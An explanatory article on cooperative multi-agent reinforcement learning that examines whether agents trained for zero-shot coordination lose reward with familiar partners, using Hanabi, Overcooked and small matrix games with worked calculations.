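# Do cooperative agents that adapt to many partners lose reward with the partners they know?

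## Partners, conventions and three ways to measure the loss

Cooperative agents are programs that work with one or more partners and share a reward with them. Most learn by trial and error over millions or billions of moves, usually by practicing with a copy of themselves. An agent trained this way can become very good with its copy but nearly useless with anyone else. Researchers have responded with training methods that prepare an agent for many partners. They still disagree about what, if anything, such an agent loses when it plays with a partner it already knows.

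Agents trained together can develop conventions that an agent from another training run doesn't know, as happens in the card game Hanabi. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and may tell a partner only which of the partner's cards have a given colour or number. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) trained agents that used a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean "play your newest card". The partner did so on its next move in over 80% of cases. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) describe an agent from a different training run that used colour hints to mark a teammate's fourth card as safe to throw away. If that agent received the "red" hint from one of the first agents, it would probably discard a card when it should have played one.

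Foerster and colleagues estimate, however, that their agents got roughly 40% of their information about hidden cards through private signals, and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards. An agent that avoids private signals to suit strangers may therefore lose useful information.

The problem is now practical because agents from different makers meet as peers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that work well together when they treat each other as tools but struggle when they treat each other as distinct, long-lived peers. It adds that deployed agents presumably "won't all be Claudes". Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that agents built on frontier language models have trouble coordinating even in minimal test environments.

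### Policies, partners and conventions

In the usual mathematical model, several agents act in one environment, each sees only part of it, and they all share one reward function. An agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, which maps its history of observations and actions to a probability for each possible action. Let $J(a,b)$ be the team's expected total reward when policy $a$ plays with policy $b$, averaged over the two ways of assigning the policies to player positions.

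In *self-play* an agent trains with a copy of itself, and its *self-play score* is the reward it earns with that partner. Training starts from random numbers, so ten runs of the same program can end in ten different policies. *Cross-play* pairs the policies from separate runs, which have never met. For $S$ runs that produce policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_S$, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the two averages, which in the notation used here are

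$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J(\pi_i,\pi_i) \qquad\qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$$

The scores form a table with one row and one column per run. With ten runs, the average self-play score is the mean of the ten diagonal cells, and the average cross-play score is the mean of the other ninety.

A *convention* is an arbitrary habit that helps only when both partners share it. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses language as an example. Two agents that both use English can cooperate, as can two that both use French, but a mixed pair cannot. A policy may be compatible with several conventions, as a bilingual person is with two languages, and choose between them according to the partner. Some conventions also yield more reward than others.

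A *specialist* is a policy trained for the highest reward with one partner, while a *partner-robust policy* is trained to score well with many. A *known partner* is one the agent trained with or could have trained with. Any other partner is a *stranger*. *Zero-shot coordination* means working well with independently trained strangers at the first meeting, with no further learning. The *best response* to a partner is the policy that earns the most reward with that partner.

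### Three subtractions

Papers on this subject report three different quantities as a loss or a gap, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

*Self-play loss* compares training methods. It is the best self-play score among comparable methods $m$, minus the self-play score of the robust policy $r$:

$$\text{self-play loss}(r) = \max_{m} SP(m) - SP(r)$$

This is the reward that a team made up only of copies of the robust agent loses. It doesn't directly measure the loss with any other partner, and it depends on which methods count as comparable.

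The *best-response gap* holds one partner $p$ fixed and asks how much more the ideal teammate for $p$ would have earned:

$$\text{best-response gap}(r,p) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi,p) - J(r,p)$$

Of the three, this comes closest to the question of what an adaptable agent loses with a partner it knows. It can never be negative. The maximum runs over all policies, the robust policy is one of them, and so the best response earns at least as much as the robust policy does. Whether a robust agent ever *beats* the best response is therefore not worth asking. The useful questions are how large the gap is and what would shrink it. (In practice nobody has the exact best response, and researchers train an approximation. A measured gap can dip below zero when the approximation is poor.)

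The *self-play minus cross-play gap*, $\overline{SP}-\overline{XP}$, uses scores from only one training method. Wolski and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions from training, and a small gap as a sign that they do as well with unseen partners as with seen ones. However, the gap is also zero for a method whose agents all play equally badly with everyone.

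A made-up game shows how a policy's measured loss can depend on both the measure and the partner. Two players each choose left, right or wait. The team earns 10 if both go left or both go right, and nothing if they go in different directions. If either player waits, the team earns 6 whatever the other does. Suppose that self-play training produces an always-left policy half the time and an always-right policy the other half. These specialists score 10 with their copies and about 5 in cross-play, for a gap of 5. A policy that always waits scores 6 with every partner, including its copy, so its self-play minus cross-play gap is zero. Its self-play loss is 4, because the specialists score 10 with their copies. Its best-response gap with an always-left partner is also 4, since going left would have earned 10. With a copy of itself, its best-response gap is zero, because no choice earns more than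 6 when the partner waits.

The self-play minus cross-play gap also has causes other than conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) list two in *OvercookedV2*: training runs that ended in poor policies, and policies that fail in situations not seen in training. They built a small game to isolate the second cause. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, and whether its number is odd or even depends on the animal. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can always tell from whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses, so the pair needs no convention. Ten pairs trained in self-play still failed in cross-play, because each Bob had overfitted to its own Alice's choice of button. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed perfectly with every Alice.

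Cross-play partners may also be too similar to count as strangers, because they come from the same code and differ only in their random starting numbers. Wolski and colleagues checked how much this matters for Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary choices between equivalent options. They varied the details of the code to get eleven working implementations, with eight runs each, in a cooperative game called Yokai. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one, which is no meaningful difference. The similarity therefore seems to matter little for this method in this game, but the test doesn't show how agents fare with partners trained by another method or with people.

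### The best-response gap as a ratio

Raw points make the best-response gap hard to compare across partners. A loss of 20 points is minor with a skilled partner who could have helped the team to 200, and serious with a weak one whose best possible teammate would have reached 40. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, therefore divide instead of subtracting. Their *Best Response Proximity* is

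$$\text{BR-Prox}(r,p) = \frac{J(r,p)}{J(\widehat{BR}(p),\,p)}$$

where $\widehat{BR}(p)$ is an approximate best response that they train for partner $p$. A value of 1 means that the agent did as well as this tailor-made teammate. In the example, the agent scores 0.9 with the skilled partner and 0.5 with the weak one. To sum up results over many partners, Wang and colleagues take the mean of the middle half of the ratios, so that a few extreme pairings do not dominate, and they recommend publishing the spread as well.

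The ratio overstates the tested agent's performance if the best-response agent in the denominator learned badly. The results also depend on the choice of partners. When Wang and colleagues ranked five methods in one cooking layout, the ranking with ordinary self-play agents as partners had a correlation of only 0.10 with the ranking with human partners.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Most of the evidence comes from two games, and they test rather different things.

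Hanabi is for two to five players. The deck holds fifty cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, so 25 is a perfect score. In the two-player game each player holds five cards. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint must point out every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand, and it uses up one of eight tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. If a player plays a card that does not fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and losing all three ends the game.

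Conventions are valuable because hints are scarce. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to state both the colour and the number of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good teams therefore also infer information from which hint a player chose to give. A *grounded policy* uses only what hints literally reveal.

Papers differ in how they score a team that loses its third life, which affects comparisons between them. The published rules give that team zero, but many researchers count the cards it played up to that point. The choice makes little difference for a strong team of copies. The agents of Foerster and colleagues averaged 24.17 under the lenient count and 23.92 under the published rules. The choice matters much more when agents play with strangers, who misread signals and lose lives.

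Overcooked is a video game about cooking in a shared kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the simplified version that later research uses. Two cooks move around a small grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, and a round lasts 400 steps. The five standard kitchens pose different problems:

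- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks keep bumping into each other.
- In Asymmetric Advantages each cook is better placed for different jobs.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, and the cooks collide unless they go round it the same way.
- In Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a dish alone.
- In Counter Circuit it pays to pass onions across a counter rather than carry them around it.

In Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has private information to communicate. This is the main difference from Hanabi, and Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to remove it. In their version, the cooks see only their surroundings and the recipe changes. In some kitchens, only one cook can see which recipe is wanted. That cook can signal it by moving or by placing items on a counter, but the two cooks need a shared convention for the signal to work. Some layouts also have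 a button that shows the recipe to both cooks but deducts points when pressed.

### What happened when agents met strangers

The Hanabi Challenge showed in 2019 that agents trained by self-play can do badly with unfamiliar partners. Bard and colleagues tested two learning methods, ACHA and Rainbow. ACHA trained for 20 billion steps, and its best two-player agent averaged 22.73 points with its own copy. Rainbow trained for 100 million steps and reached 20.64. They then took ten independently trained ACHA agents and the best Rainbow agent and had each play 1,000 games with every other. All scored 20 or more with their own copies, but their scores fell sharply with each other, and some agents got essentially zero with every partner except their own copy. The scoring rule makes the drop look steeper, because a team loses all its points after too many misunderstandings.

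The cross-play gap measures reliance only on conventions that differ between runs, as a side observation in the same paper illustrates. Separate Rainbow runs ended up with nearly identical strategies, in which a hint about a number typically meant that the newest card was playable. This convention failed with ACHA agents, but cross-play among Rainbow agents alone would probably have shown only a small gap because they all shared it.

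Carroll and colleagues asked the same question about people. They recorded pairs of humans playing Overcooked, about 16 games per kitchen, and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the recordings. One model served as a training partner, and the other, the "human proxy", stood in for a real person in the tests. Agents trained in self-play, or in a small population of other agents, played very well with themselves but struggled to match even a plain imitation of human play when paired with the proxy. Agents that had trained with the first imitation model did much better with it. The failures were often simple. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, for example, the self-play agent had only ever used the top pot, and it waited there while the human filled the bottom one.

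Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly against the human proxy, which gives a rough best response. Even this agent earned less than the self-play agents earned with their own copies, because the proxy is a weaker player. Part of the drop from self-play to play with humans is therefore unavoidable. Measuring against the best response is more practical because it doesn't count that part as a failure to cooperate.

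A study with 60 online participants gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The agent trained with a human model did better than its rivals in three kitchens and about as well as the better rival in the other two. Its lead over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance when all games were counted (p = .06), but was significant after the researchers removed games in which people had not tried to cooperate.

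Gessler and colleagues give the clearest Overcooked figures for how much reward drops when independently trained agents play together. They trained ten agents per kitchen. They also trained a second set that started its practice rounds from a wide range of situations, gathered by letting different agents play together. The agents in this second set still practised only with copies of themselves.

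| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Ordinary self-play agents had no trouble with unfamiliar partners in two of the kitchens. In the other three, varied starts recovered much of the lost reward, and they didn't lower the self-play score by more than a point in any kitchen. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the trouble in the original Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. Carroll and colleagues had thought this explanation unlikely, partly because their planning agents, which can cope with any situation, also did badly with the human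 proxy. Both groups may be right, since playing with a slow, error-prone human is different from playing with another well-trained agent.

Self-play scores from different papers are not directly comparable. *LLM-Coordination* (2023) lists scores of 198.8 in Cramped Room and 122.3 in Counter Circuit for PPO, while Gessler and colleagues got 259 and 163 with the same algorithm. The difference in Cramped Room is worth three soups. A self-play loss calculated by taking one number from each paper could easily reflect differences in code or training rather than reward lost to robustness.

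In OvercookedV2, where conventions do help, a method with a small gap between self-play and cross-play scores still had a large self-play loss. In the simpler of two kitchens with a recipe button, ordinary self-play agents averaged 154 points with their copies and −55 in cross-play (wrong dishes can reduce the score), a reported gap of 210. Gessler and colleagues also tried Fictitious Co-Play, which trains one agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions. It averaged 64 with its copy and 46 in cross-play, with a reported gap of only 22. It scored highest of the four methods with strangers, but its self-play loss was 92 points against the best score in that kitchen, 156. Robustness may not account for the whole loss, because Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population and, as they point out, a Fictitious Co-Play agent never trains with its own copy, so its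 partner in the self-play test may have been a stranger to it.

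## The case that robustness must cost reward

The 92 points that Fictitious Co-Play lost in OvercookedV2 may be due to that particular training method. A stronger view is that any method must lose some reward, because part of what a good team earns comes from arbitrary choices that its members happen to share. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots on a collision course, each of which can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Robots that trained together swerve in compatible directions, while robots from separate training runs crash half the time. A robot that slows down for everyone avoids these crashes, but it also slows down for the partner it trained with, when swerving would have earned more.

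On this view, an agent that cannot tell its partners apart has to treat them all alike, even though partners from separate training runs often have different conventions. It can keep the convention it shares with a known partner and clash with strangers who use another, or drop that convention and earn less with the known partner.

### A trade-off in one move

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, describe a game like that of left, right and wait, except that a clash costs the team reward. ("Dec-POMDP" is the technical name for the standard model of cooperative agents.) Two players choose one of three actions at the same moment, and the team earns the number where the row and column meet:

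$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The team earns 2 if both players choose action 1 or both choose action 2, and loses 2 if one chooses action 1 and the other action 2. If either player chooses action 3, the team earns 1. The best self-play teams always play action 1 or always play action 2, and a large population of such specialists averages 0 in cross-play. The safe policy, which always plays action 3, earns 1 with everyone.

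Suppose that an agent's known partner always plays action 1, and that strangers play action 1 or 2 equally often. The agent plays action 1 with probability $a$ and action 3 otherwise. It has no use for action 2, which loses 2 with the known partner and averages 0 with strangers, so action 3 is better with both. Its expected rewards are

$$\text{known partner: } 2a + (1-a) = 1+a \qquad\qquad \text{strangers: } 0\cdot a + (1-a) = 1-a$$

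The two rewards always add up to 2, so each extra point with the known partner means one point less with strangers. The best response to the known partner earns 2, so the agent's best-response gap is $2-(1+a) = 1-a$, which is also its reward with strangers.

The best choice of $a$ depends on how often the agent meets each kind of partner. If the known partner makes up a share $k$ of all meetings, the average reward is

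$$k(1+a) + (1-k)(1-a) = 1 + a(2k-1)$$

The average reward rises with $a$ if $k is more than one half and falls if $k$ is less. Specialising therefore averages more than the safe policy only if the agent meets its known partner more than half the time. If 90% of meetings are with the known partner, the specialist averages 1.8, against 1 for the safe policy. At 20% it averages 0.4. Mixing the two actions never averages more than the better action alone.

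The trade-off depends on the penalty for clashing and on how many strangers play action 1. If a clash paid 0 instead of −2, there would be no trade-off, because a specialist would average 1 with strangers, as much as the safe policy, and still earn 2 with its known partner. The trade-off also disappears if at least three quarters of strangers play action 1, because then the specialist again averages 1 or more with them. Something like this happened with the Rainbow agents in Hanabi, whose separate training runs ended in nearly the same convention.

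### What it costs to do without a signal

In Forkel and colleagues' game, the safe action simply earns less. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) built a game that shows where such a difference can come from. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light at no penalty, take a penalty of 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns 0.5.

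The light has no built-in meaning, so "on" can stand for a cat or a dog, and either code works perfectly if both players use it. Hu and colleagues trained ten agents in self-play and then paired Alices and Bobs from all the runs. About half the pairs earned 10 and the others lost 10, for an average of about 0. Removing the barrier earns 10 − 5 = 5, both with the original partner and across runs, because Bob can then see the animal. This is the best grounded policy in the game, and the training method the paper is named after found it.

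Here the robust policy's self-play loss is 5, because removing the barrier reduces the reward by 5. Forkel and colleagues use versions of the game in which removing it reduces the reward by 3 or 8, and the safe policy then earns 7 or 2. If the reduction were more than 9, Alice would do better to end the game for a reward of 1, so the loss can never exceed 9. In general, the loss is the reward given up by using the best substitute for the convention, and it will be small wherever agents can convey information clearly without giving up much reward.

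The size of the barrier penalty also changes the break-even point. If Alice uses the light, she earns 10 with a known partner who shares her code and averages 0 with strangers, so her overall average is $10k$, where $k$ is the known partner's share of her meetings. With a penalty of 5, this beats the safe policy when $k$ is above 50%, as in the matrix game. The threshold rises to 70% with a penalty of 3 and falls to 20% with a penalty of 8.

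The robust agent can lose more with a known partner than the 5 it loses in self-play. Suppose the partner is a specialist who uses the light and also guesses correctly when it can see the pet. In Alice's seat, the robust agent removes the barrier, and the team earns 5 instead of 10. In Bob's seat, it sees the light but doesn't know the code, so its best choice is to decline to guess, which earns 0.5. The team therefore averages 2.75 over the two seats. The best-response gap is 7.25, because a partner who knew the code would earn 10 in either seat.

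### Do good teammates and good strangers overlap?

An agent could be robust without losing reward if some policy were both among the best with a copy of itself and good with strangers. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) argue that these two groups of policies overlap little in some games, such as Hanabi. They are addressing ad hoc teamwork, or working with unfamiliar teammates of any origin, which researchers often take to mean playing well with any strong self-play agent. But if that agent signals in a private code, even a very capable newcomer will misread it at the first meeting. Cui and colleagues therefore left ordinary self-play agents out of their tests with unfamiliar partners.

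Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) give an extreme case in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and earn 1 with their copies, but agents from separate runs match only about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one that strangers can single out without a prior agreement. Agents trained with Other-Play choose it and earn 0.9 both with their copies and with each other. Hu and colleagues point out that it is the only lever self-play would never choose, so none of the best self-play policies is the robust policy.

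Yet the self-play loss is only 0.1. A lack of overlap among the best policies shows that there is a loss, but not how large it is. If the tenth lever gave a reward of 0.2, two strangers would still do better by both choosing it than by guessing among the other nine, and the loss would be 0.8.

The tenth lever is also safe only with partners who reason the same way. Treutlein and colleagues note that an agent trained to play with a population of self-play agents would choose at random among the nine levers that pay 1, because those partners never pull the tenth. Similarly, if a known partner always pulls one particular lever of the nine, the Other-Play agent earns nothing, while the best response earns 1. The Other-Play agent's best-response gap with that partner is therefore 1, compared with its self-play loss of 0.1.

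Scores from Hanabi fit this pattern. Researchers tested several agents with two partners, Rank Bot, which mostly uses number hints to mark a playable card, and Color Bot, which prefers colour hints. Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 points with Rank Bot and 4.05 with Color Bot, while off-belief agents averaged 14.46 and 21.78. Cui and colleagues trained a sequence of agents, each to play well with the one before it, and then a final agent to play well with all of them. That agent scored 17.01 and 17.62. Its scores were the most even of the three, but they were about 6 points below the Other-Play agents' with Rank Bot and about 4 below the off-belief agents' with Color Bot. All three averaged more than 23 with copies of themselves, so self-play scores alone would not have shown these differences.

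This is only suggestive, because Rank Bot was one of the Other-Play agents, which gave that method an advantage, and results from three agents cannot rule out a policy that does well with both partners. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) nevertheless accept the overlap argument in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*. They think it can be unreasonable, at least in Hanabi, to expect one algorithm to play well with every expert partner at the first meeting, and they conclude that agents should learn to adapt quickly after they meet.

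### Conventions without labels

A natural response is to forbid arbitrary choices. A *symmetry* of a game is a relabelling that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping actions 1 and 2 in the matrix game. A policy respects the symmetry if it treats interchangeable options alike, as the policy of always playing action 3 does. Treutlein and colleagues found a simple example in which two agents play optimally within this restriction but do not work well together.

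Two players pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 in a round if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they do not. After the first round, each sees what the other pulled. The levers are interchangeable, so agents that respect the symmetry have to choose at random in the first round, where they average 0. If they fail to match, they choose at random again. If they do match, they can make sure of matching again, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching to the other lever. Both plans earn

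$$0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = 0.5$$

and Treutlein and colleagues prove that both are optimal for Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round leads to a certain mismatch in the second, and the expected total is −0.5. In a population where half the agents repeat and half switch, the average is 0, which is no better than pulling levers at random throughout. A self-play team that always pulls the same lever earns 2.

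Treutlein and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained agents. Different runs of Other-Play learned different plans, and agents from those runs failed when paired with each other. They addressed the problem with a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains up to 32 candidate policies and keeps the one that scores highest on a function all designers share. Cross-play scores then came close to the best possible.

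However, the scoring function was a neural network with random weights, so the designers had only moved the arbitrary agreement to an earlier stage. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that zero-shot coordination needs a better definition. Some tie-breaking rules are less arbitrary, such as "repeat what worked" in the lever game. But Treutlein and colleagues also describe a three-round game in which no such rule helps. After a mismatch, the optimal policies make one particular player switch levers, and the choice of player looks arbitrary.

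It is unclear how often this happens in larger games. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it could explain why the basic version of Other-Play scored 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi. In Yokai, where differences in code hardly affected Other-Play agents, Wolski and colleagues noticed that cross-play scores tended to cluster around several values. Incompatible habits could produce such clusters, but so could a few poorly trained agents, and they found poorly trained agents in at least one of their implementations.

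### When the better option is riskier

Robustness can reduce reward even when players have no arbitrary convention to agree on. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) studies a stag hunt, in which each of two players hunts either a stag or a hare. A player who hunts hare always earns 2, while a player who hunts stag earns 4 if the other does too and nothing otherwise. Both players would prefer to catch the stag, but hunting it has the higher expected reward only if the other player joins in more than half the time.

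Gonzales and colleagues turned this into a game on a small grid and trained agents with different degrees of caution. The bolder agents learned to hunt stags and earned team rewards near 60 in self-play, while the most cautious hunted hares and earned about 20. When the researchers made partners act wrongly some of the time, the cautious agents kept most of their reward and the bolder ones lost much of theirs. The most cautious agents gave up about two thirds of the self-play reward for this robustness.

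The loss was much smaller in Overcooked, where moderate caution did not substantially reduce self-play rewards. When the partner took a fixed, unhelpful action 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their reward, while the boldest agents and those trained without risk aversion kept less than 40%. Overcooked apparently has no option like hunting the stag, which is much better than the alternative but fails completely if the partner does not join in.

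### What the argument assumes

The calculations above are correct, but they apply to a narrow situation. Hu and colleagues defined zero-shot coordination in 2020 as a setting where designers may agree on a learning method but not on a strategy, and their agents meet only once. The matrix game is even more restrictive because it lasts a single move, so an agent has nothing to remember and no behaviour to observe before it acts.

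The trade-off also depends on the agent not knowing who its partner is. Suppose the known partner in the matrix game wore a name tag. The agent could play action 1 with it and action 3 with everyone else, earning 2 and 1 respectively. Its average would be $1+k$, while the best policy that ignores the tag earns the larger of 1 and $2k$. The tag helps most when the agent meets the known partner half the time, raising the average from 1 to 1.5. If the game lasted several rounds, the partner's early moves could identify it instead.

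Agents may not even need to identify a partner if they can reach an agreement while they play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which two players must privately pick the same card out of five. Self-play agents always succeeded with their own partners but did no better than chance with strangers. Other-Play agents did no better than chance with either, since they had no way to settle on a card. Benintendi and colleagues then let each agent see which parts of the scene its partner's neural network was attending to, and trained the agents to focus on the same objects. The agents had seven steps to converge on a card before the final choice. They succeeded 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% with strangers.

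This extra channel removed most of the loss in the card game, but its effect varied elsewhere. In a foraging game where two agents must collect each apple together, the agents that shared their attention scored higher than every rival method, both with their own partners and with strangers. In an OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook knows the recipe, agents that shared attention averaged 143 points with their own partners and 132 with strangers. The agents with the best self-play score in that kitchen scored 209 with their own partners and averaged 121 with strangers, so sharing attention still left a self-play loss of about 65 points. The cooks could share attention only where their fields of view overlapped, and there was no overlap for about a third of the round.

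## The case that an agent with memory can have both

The matrix game of Forkel and colleagues lasts a single move, but most cooperation lasts longer, and an agent that remembers earlier moves can respond to its current partner. A policy can depend on everything the agent has observed, so one policy can contain the best responses to many partners and a rule for finding out which to use. On this view, a robust agent loses reward with a known partner only while it is finding out who that partner is.

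*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) describes the policies such an agent would need. A *minimum coverage set* includes a best response to every possible partner and no unnecessary policies. If partners in the matrix game choose their actions with fixed probabilities, the set has only three policies: always play action 1, always play action 2 and always play action 3. Action 3 is best with a partner who picks between 1 and 2 at random. An agent that could play all three policies would only have to work out which one is best with its partner.

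### Ten rounds instead of one

Suppose that the two players play the matrix game ten times and see each other's action after every round. The partner either always plays action 1, as the known partner does, or always plays action 2. Each round pays as before: 2 for a match on action 1 or 2, −2 for a clash, and 1 if either plays the safe action 3. The totals for four possible policies are:

| Agent's policy | Partner always plays 1 | Partner always plays 2 |
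| --- | --- | --- |
| Always play 1 | 20 | −20 |
| Always play 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Play 3 first, then copy the partner | 19 | 19 |
| Play 1 first, then copy the partner | 20 | 16 |

An agent that opens with the safe action and then copies its partner earns 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 with either partner. The best response earns 20, so the best-response gap is 1 in both cases. The safe policy without memory has a gap of 10.

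The agent can also open with action 1. It then earns the full 20 with its known partner, so its best-response gap with that partner is zero. It loses reward only with strangers, earning −2 + 9 × 2 = 16 with a partner of the opposite habit.

The better opening depends on the probability $p$ that the partner plays action 1. Opening with action 1 earns $20p + 16(1-p) = 16 + 4p$ on average, while the safe opening always earns 19. The agent should therefore open with action 1 only if

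$$16 + 4p > 19, \quad\text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{3}{4}$$

This rule holds for any number of rounds, because the partner reveals its habit in the first round whatever the agent does, and the remaining rounds are then worth the same. If the known partner makes up a share $k$ of all meetings and strangers are evenly split, then $p = (1+k)/2$, which exceeds three quarters when $k$ is more than one half. The break-even point is the same as in the single-round game, but the choice now affects a much smaller share of the total reward. If 90% of meetings are with the known partner, opening with action 1 averages 19.8 out of 20 and the safe opening earns 19, compared with 1.8 and 1 out of 2 in a single round.

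### The cost of identification

What the agent loses in the ten-round game is a cost of identification. Suppose that the best response earns $b$ per round, that the agent needs $m$ rounds to identify its partner, and that it loses $c$ per round during that time. Over $N$ rounds, the share of the possible reward that it loses is

$$\frac{mc}{Nb}$$

With the safe opening, $m = 1$, $c = 1$ and $b = 2$, so the agent loses 5% of the reward over ten rounds and 0.5% over a hundred. If it opens with action 1 and meets a partner of the opposite habit, it loses 20% over ten rounds and 2% over a hundred. Nekoei and colleagues measure how quickly an agent adapts by its *adaptation regret*, the total reward it loses while learning to play its best with a new partner. With the safe opening, this regret is 1 however long the game lasts.

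*ROTATE* (2025) defines a perfectly robust agent as one that earns as much as the best response with every partner. No such agent exists in the ten-round game, because no first move is ideal with both partners. The safe opening guarantees a gap of at most 1 from the best response, which is the smallest gap any agent can guarantee.

*ConventionPlay* includes a repeated matrix game in which the cost of identification is easy to calculate. Two players try to match each other's choice among eight actions, 20 times in a row, and each sees the other's last three actions. With a partner who always plays the same action, an agent that starts with no information guesses right one time in eight and can match in every later round. If a mismatch earns nothing, the best possible average is

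$$\frac{19 + \tfrac{1}{8}}{20} \approx 95.6\%$$

of the maximum. When all eight actions paid the same, agents from three earlier training methods averaged between 95.2% and 95.6%, so they lost almost nothing beyond what was unavoidable. Agents from two other methods earned less than 70%, however.

An agent loses more reward identifying its partner when there is more to find out. If some actions give more reward than others, the agent benefits from knowing whether its partner could switch to a better one. Agents trained with ConventionPlay test for this before settling on an action. With a partner fixed on the least valuable action, they took three to six rounds to match it, compared with one to three for most other methods. As a result, they earned up to about 5% less with fixed partners, a loss that is worthwhile only if some partners can adapt.

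### Where the argument can fail

The ten-round game is a favourable case because the agent can recover from a bad first move, the partner shows its habit at once and keeps to it, and the agent knows the right response to both habits. If any of these conditions fails, the loss can be much larger.

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, describe a game where an early error is permanent. Alice has two actions. She earns 2 if Bob matches her action, nothing if he plays the other one, and 1 if he plays a third, safe action. One possible Bob plays the first action until Alice plays the second, and then plays safe forever. Another plays the second action until Alice plays the first, and then plays safe forever. If Alice knew which Bob she had, she could average 2 per round with either. Since she doesn't, her first move will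 make one of them play safe forever, and the most she can average across both is 1.5, by choosing an action at random and sticking to it. She therefore loses an average of half a point per round, however long the game lasts. Loftin and Oliehoek concede that such unforgiving partners may seem unrealistic, but they find it reasonable to imagine an agent switching to a safe strategy after its partner does something unexpected.

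Errors can also matter more when the game penalizes them. Suppose a clash ends the ten-round game. Opening with action 1 still earns 20 with the known partner, but −2 with a partner of the opposite habit. The agent should choose it only if $20p - 2(1-p) > 19$, which requires $p$ to be above 21/22, or about 95%. Hanabi is a little like this, since a team has only three lives.

The partner's habit may also show too late. If it plays action 3 for nine rounds and its favourite action only in the tenth, remembering those nine rounds doesn't help, and the last round is the single-round game again, with the same trade-off. Identifying the partner is also harder if the players see only their reward and not each other's actions. The safe action earns 1 with everyone, so it no longer gives the agent any information, and the agent has to risk a clash to learn anything. If both habits are equally likely,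 opening with action 1 and then adjusting averages 18, and the expected loss from identifying the partner doubles from 1 to 2. In the game with eight actions, an agent that saw only rewards would have to try the actions one by one. It would miss 3.5 times on average, and the best possible average would fall from 95.6% to 82.5%. Rahman and colleagues faced this problem in their test games, where the only useful clue to a partner's policy was the reward at the end of each episode, so they trained agents whose memory carried over between episodes.

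A partner may change its habit during the game. Suppose it plays action 1 for five rounds and then action 2 for five. An agent that opens safely and then copies the partner's last action clashes once and earns 15. An agent that plays whichever action its partner has used most often clashes in all of the last five rounds and ends with −1. If the partner keeps changing, even the agent that copies the last action loses reward each time it has to identify the new habit, and the share of reward it loses no longer shrinks as the game gets longer.

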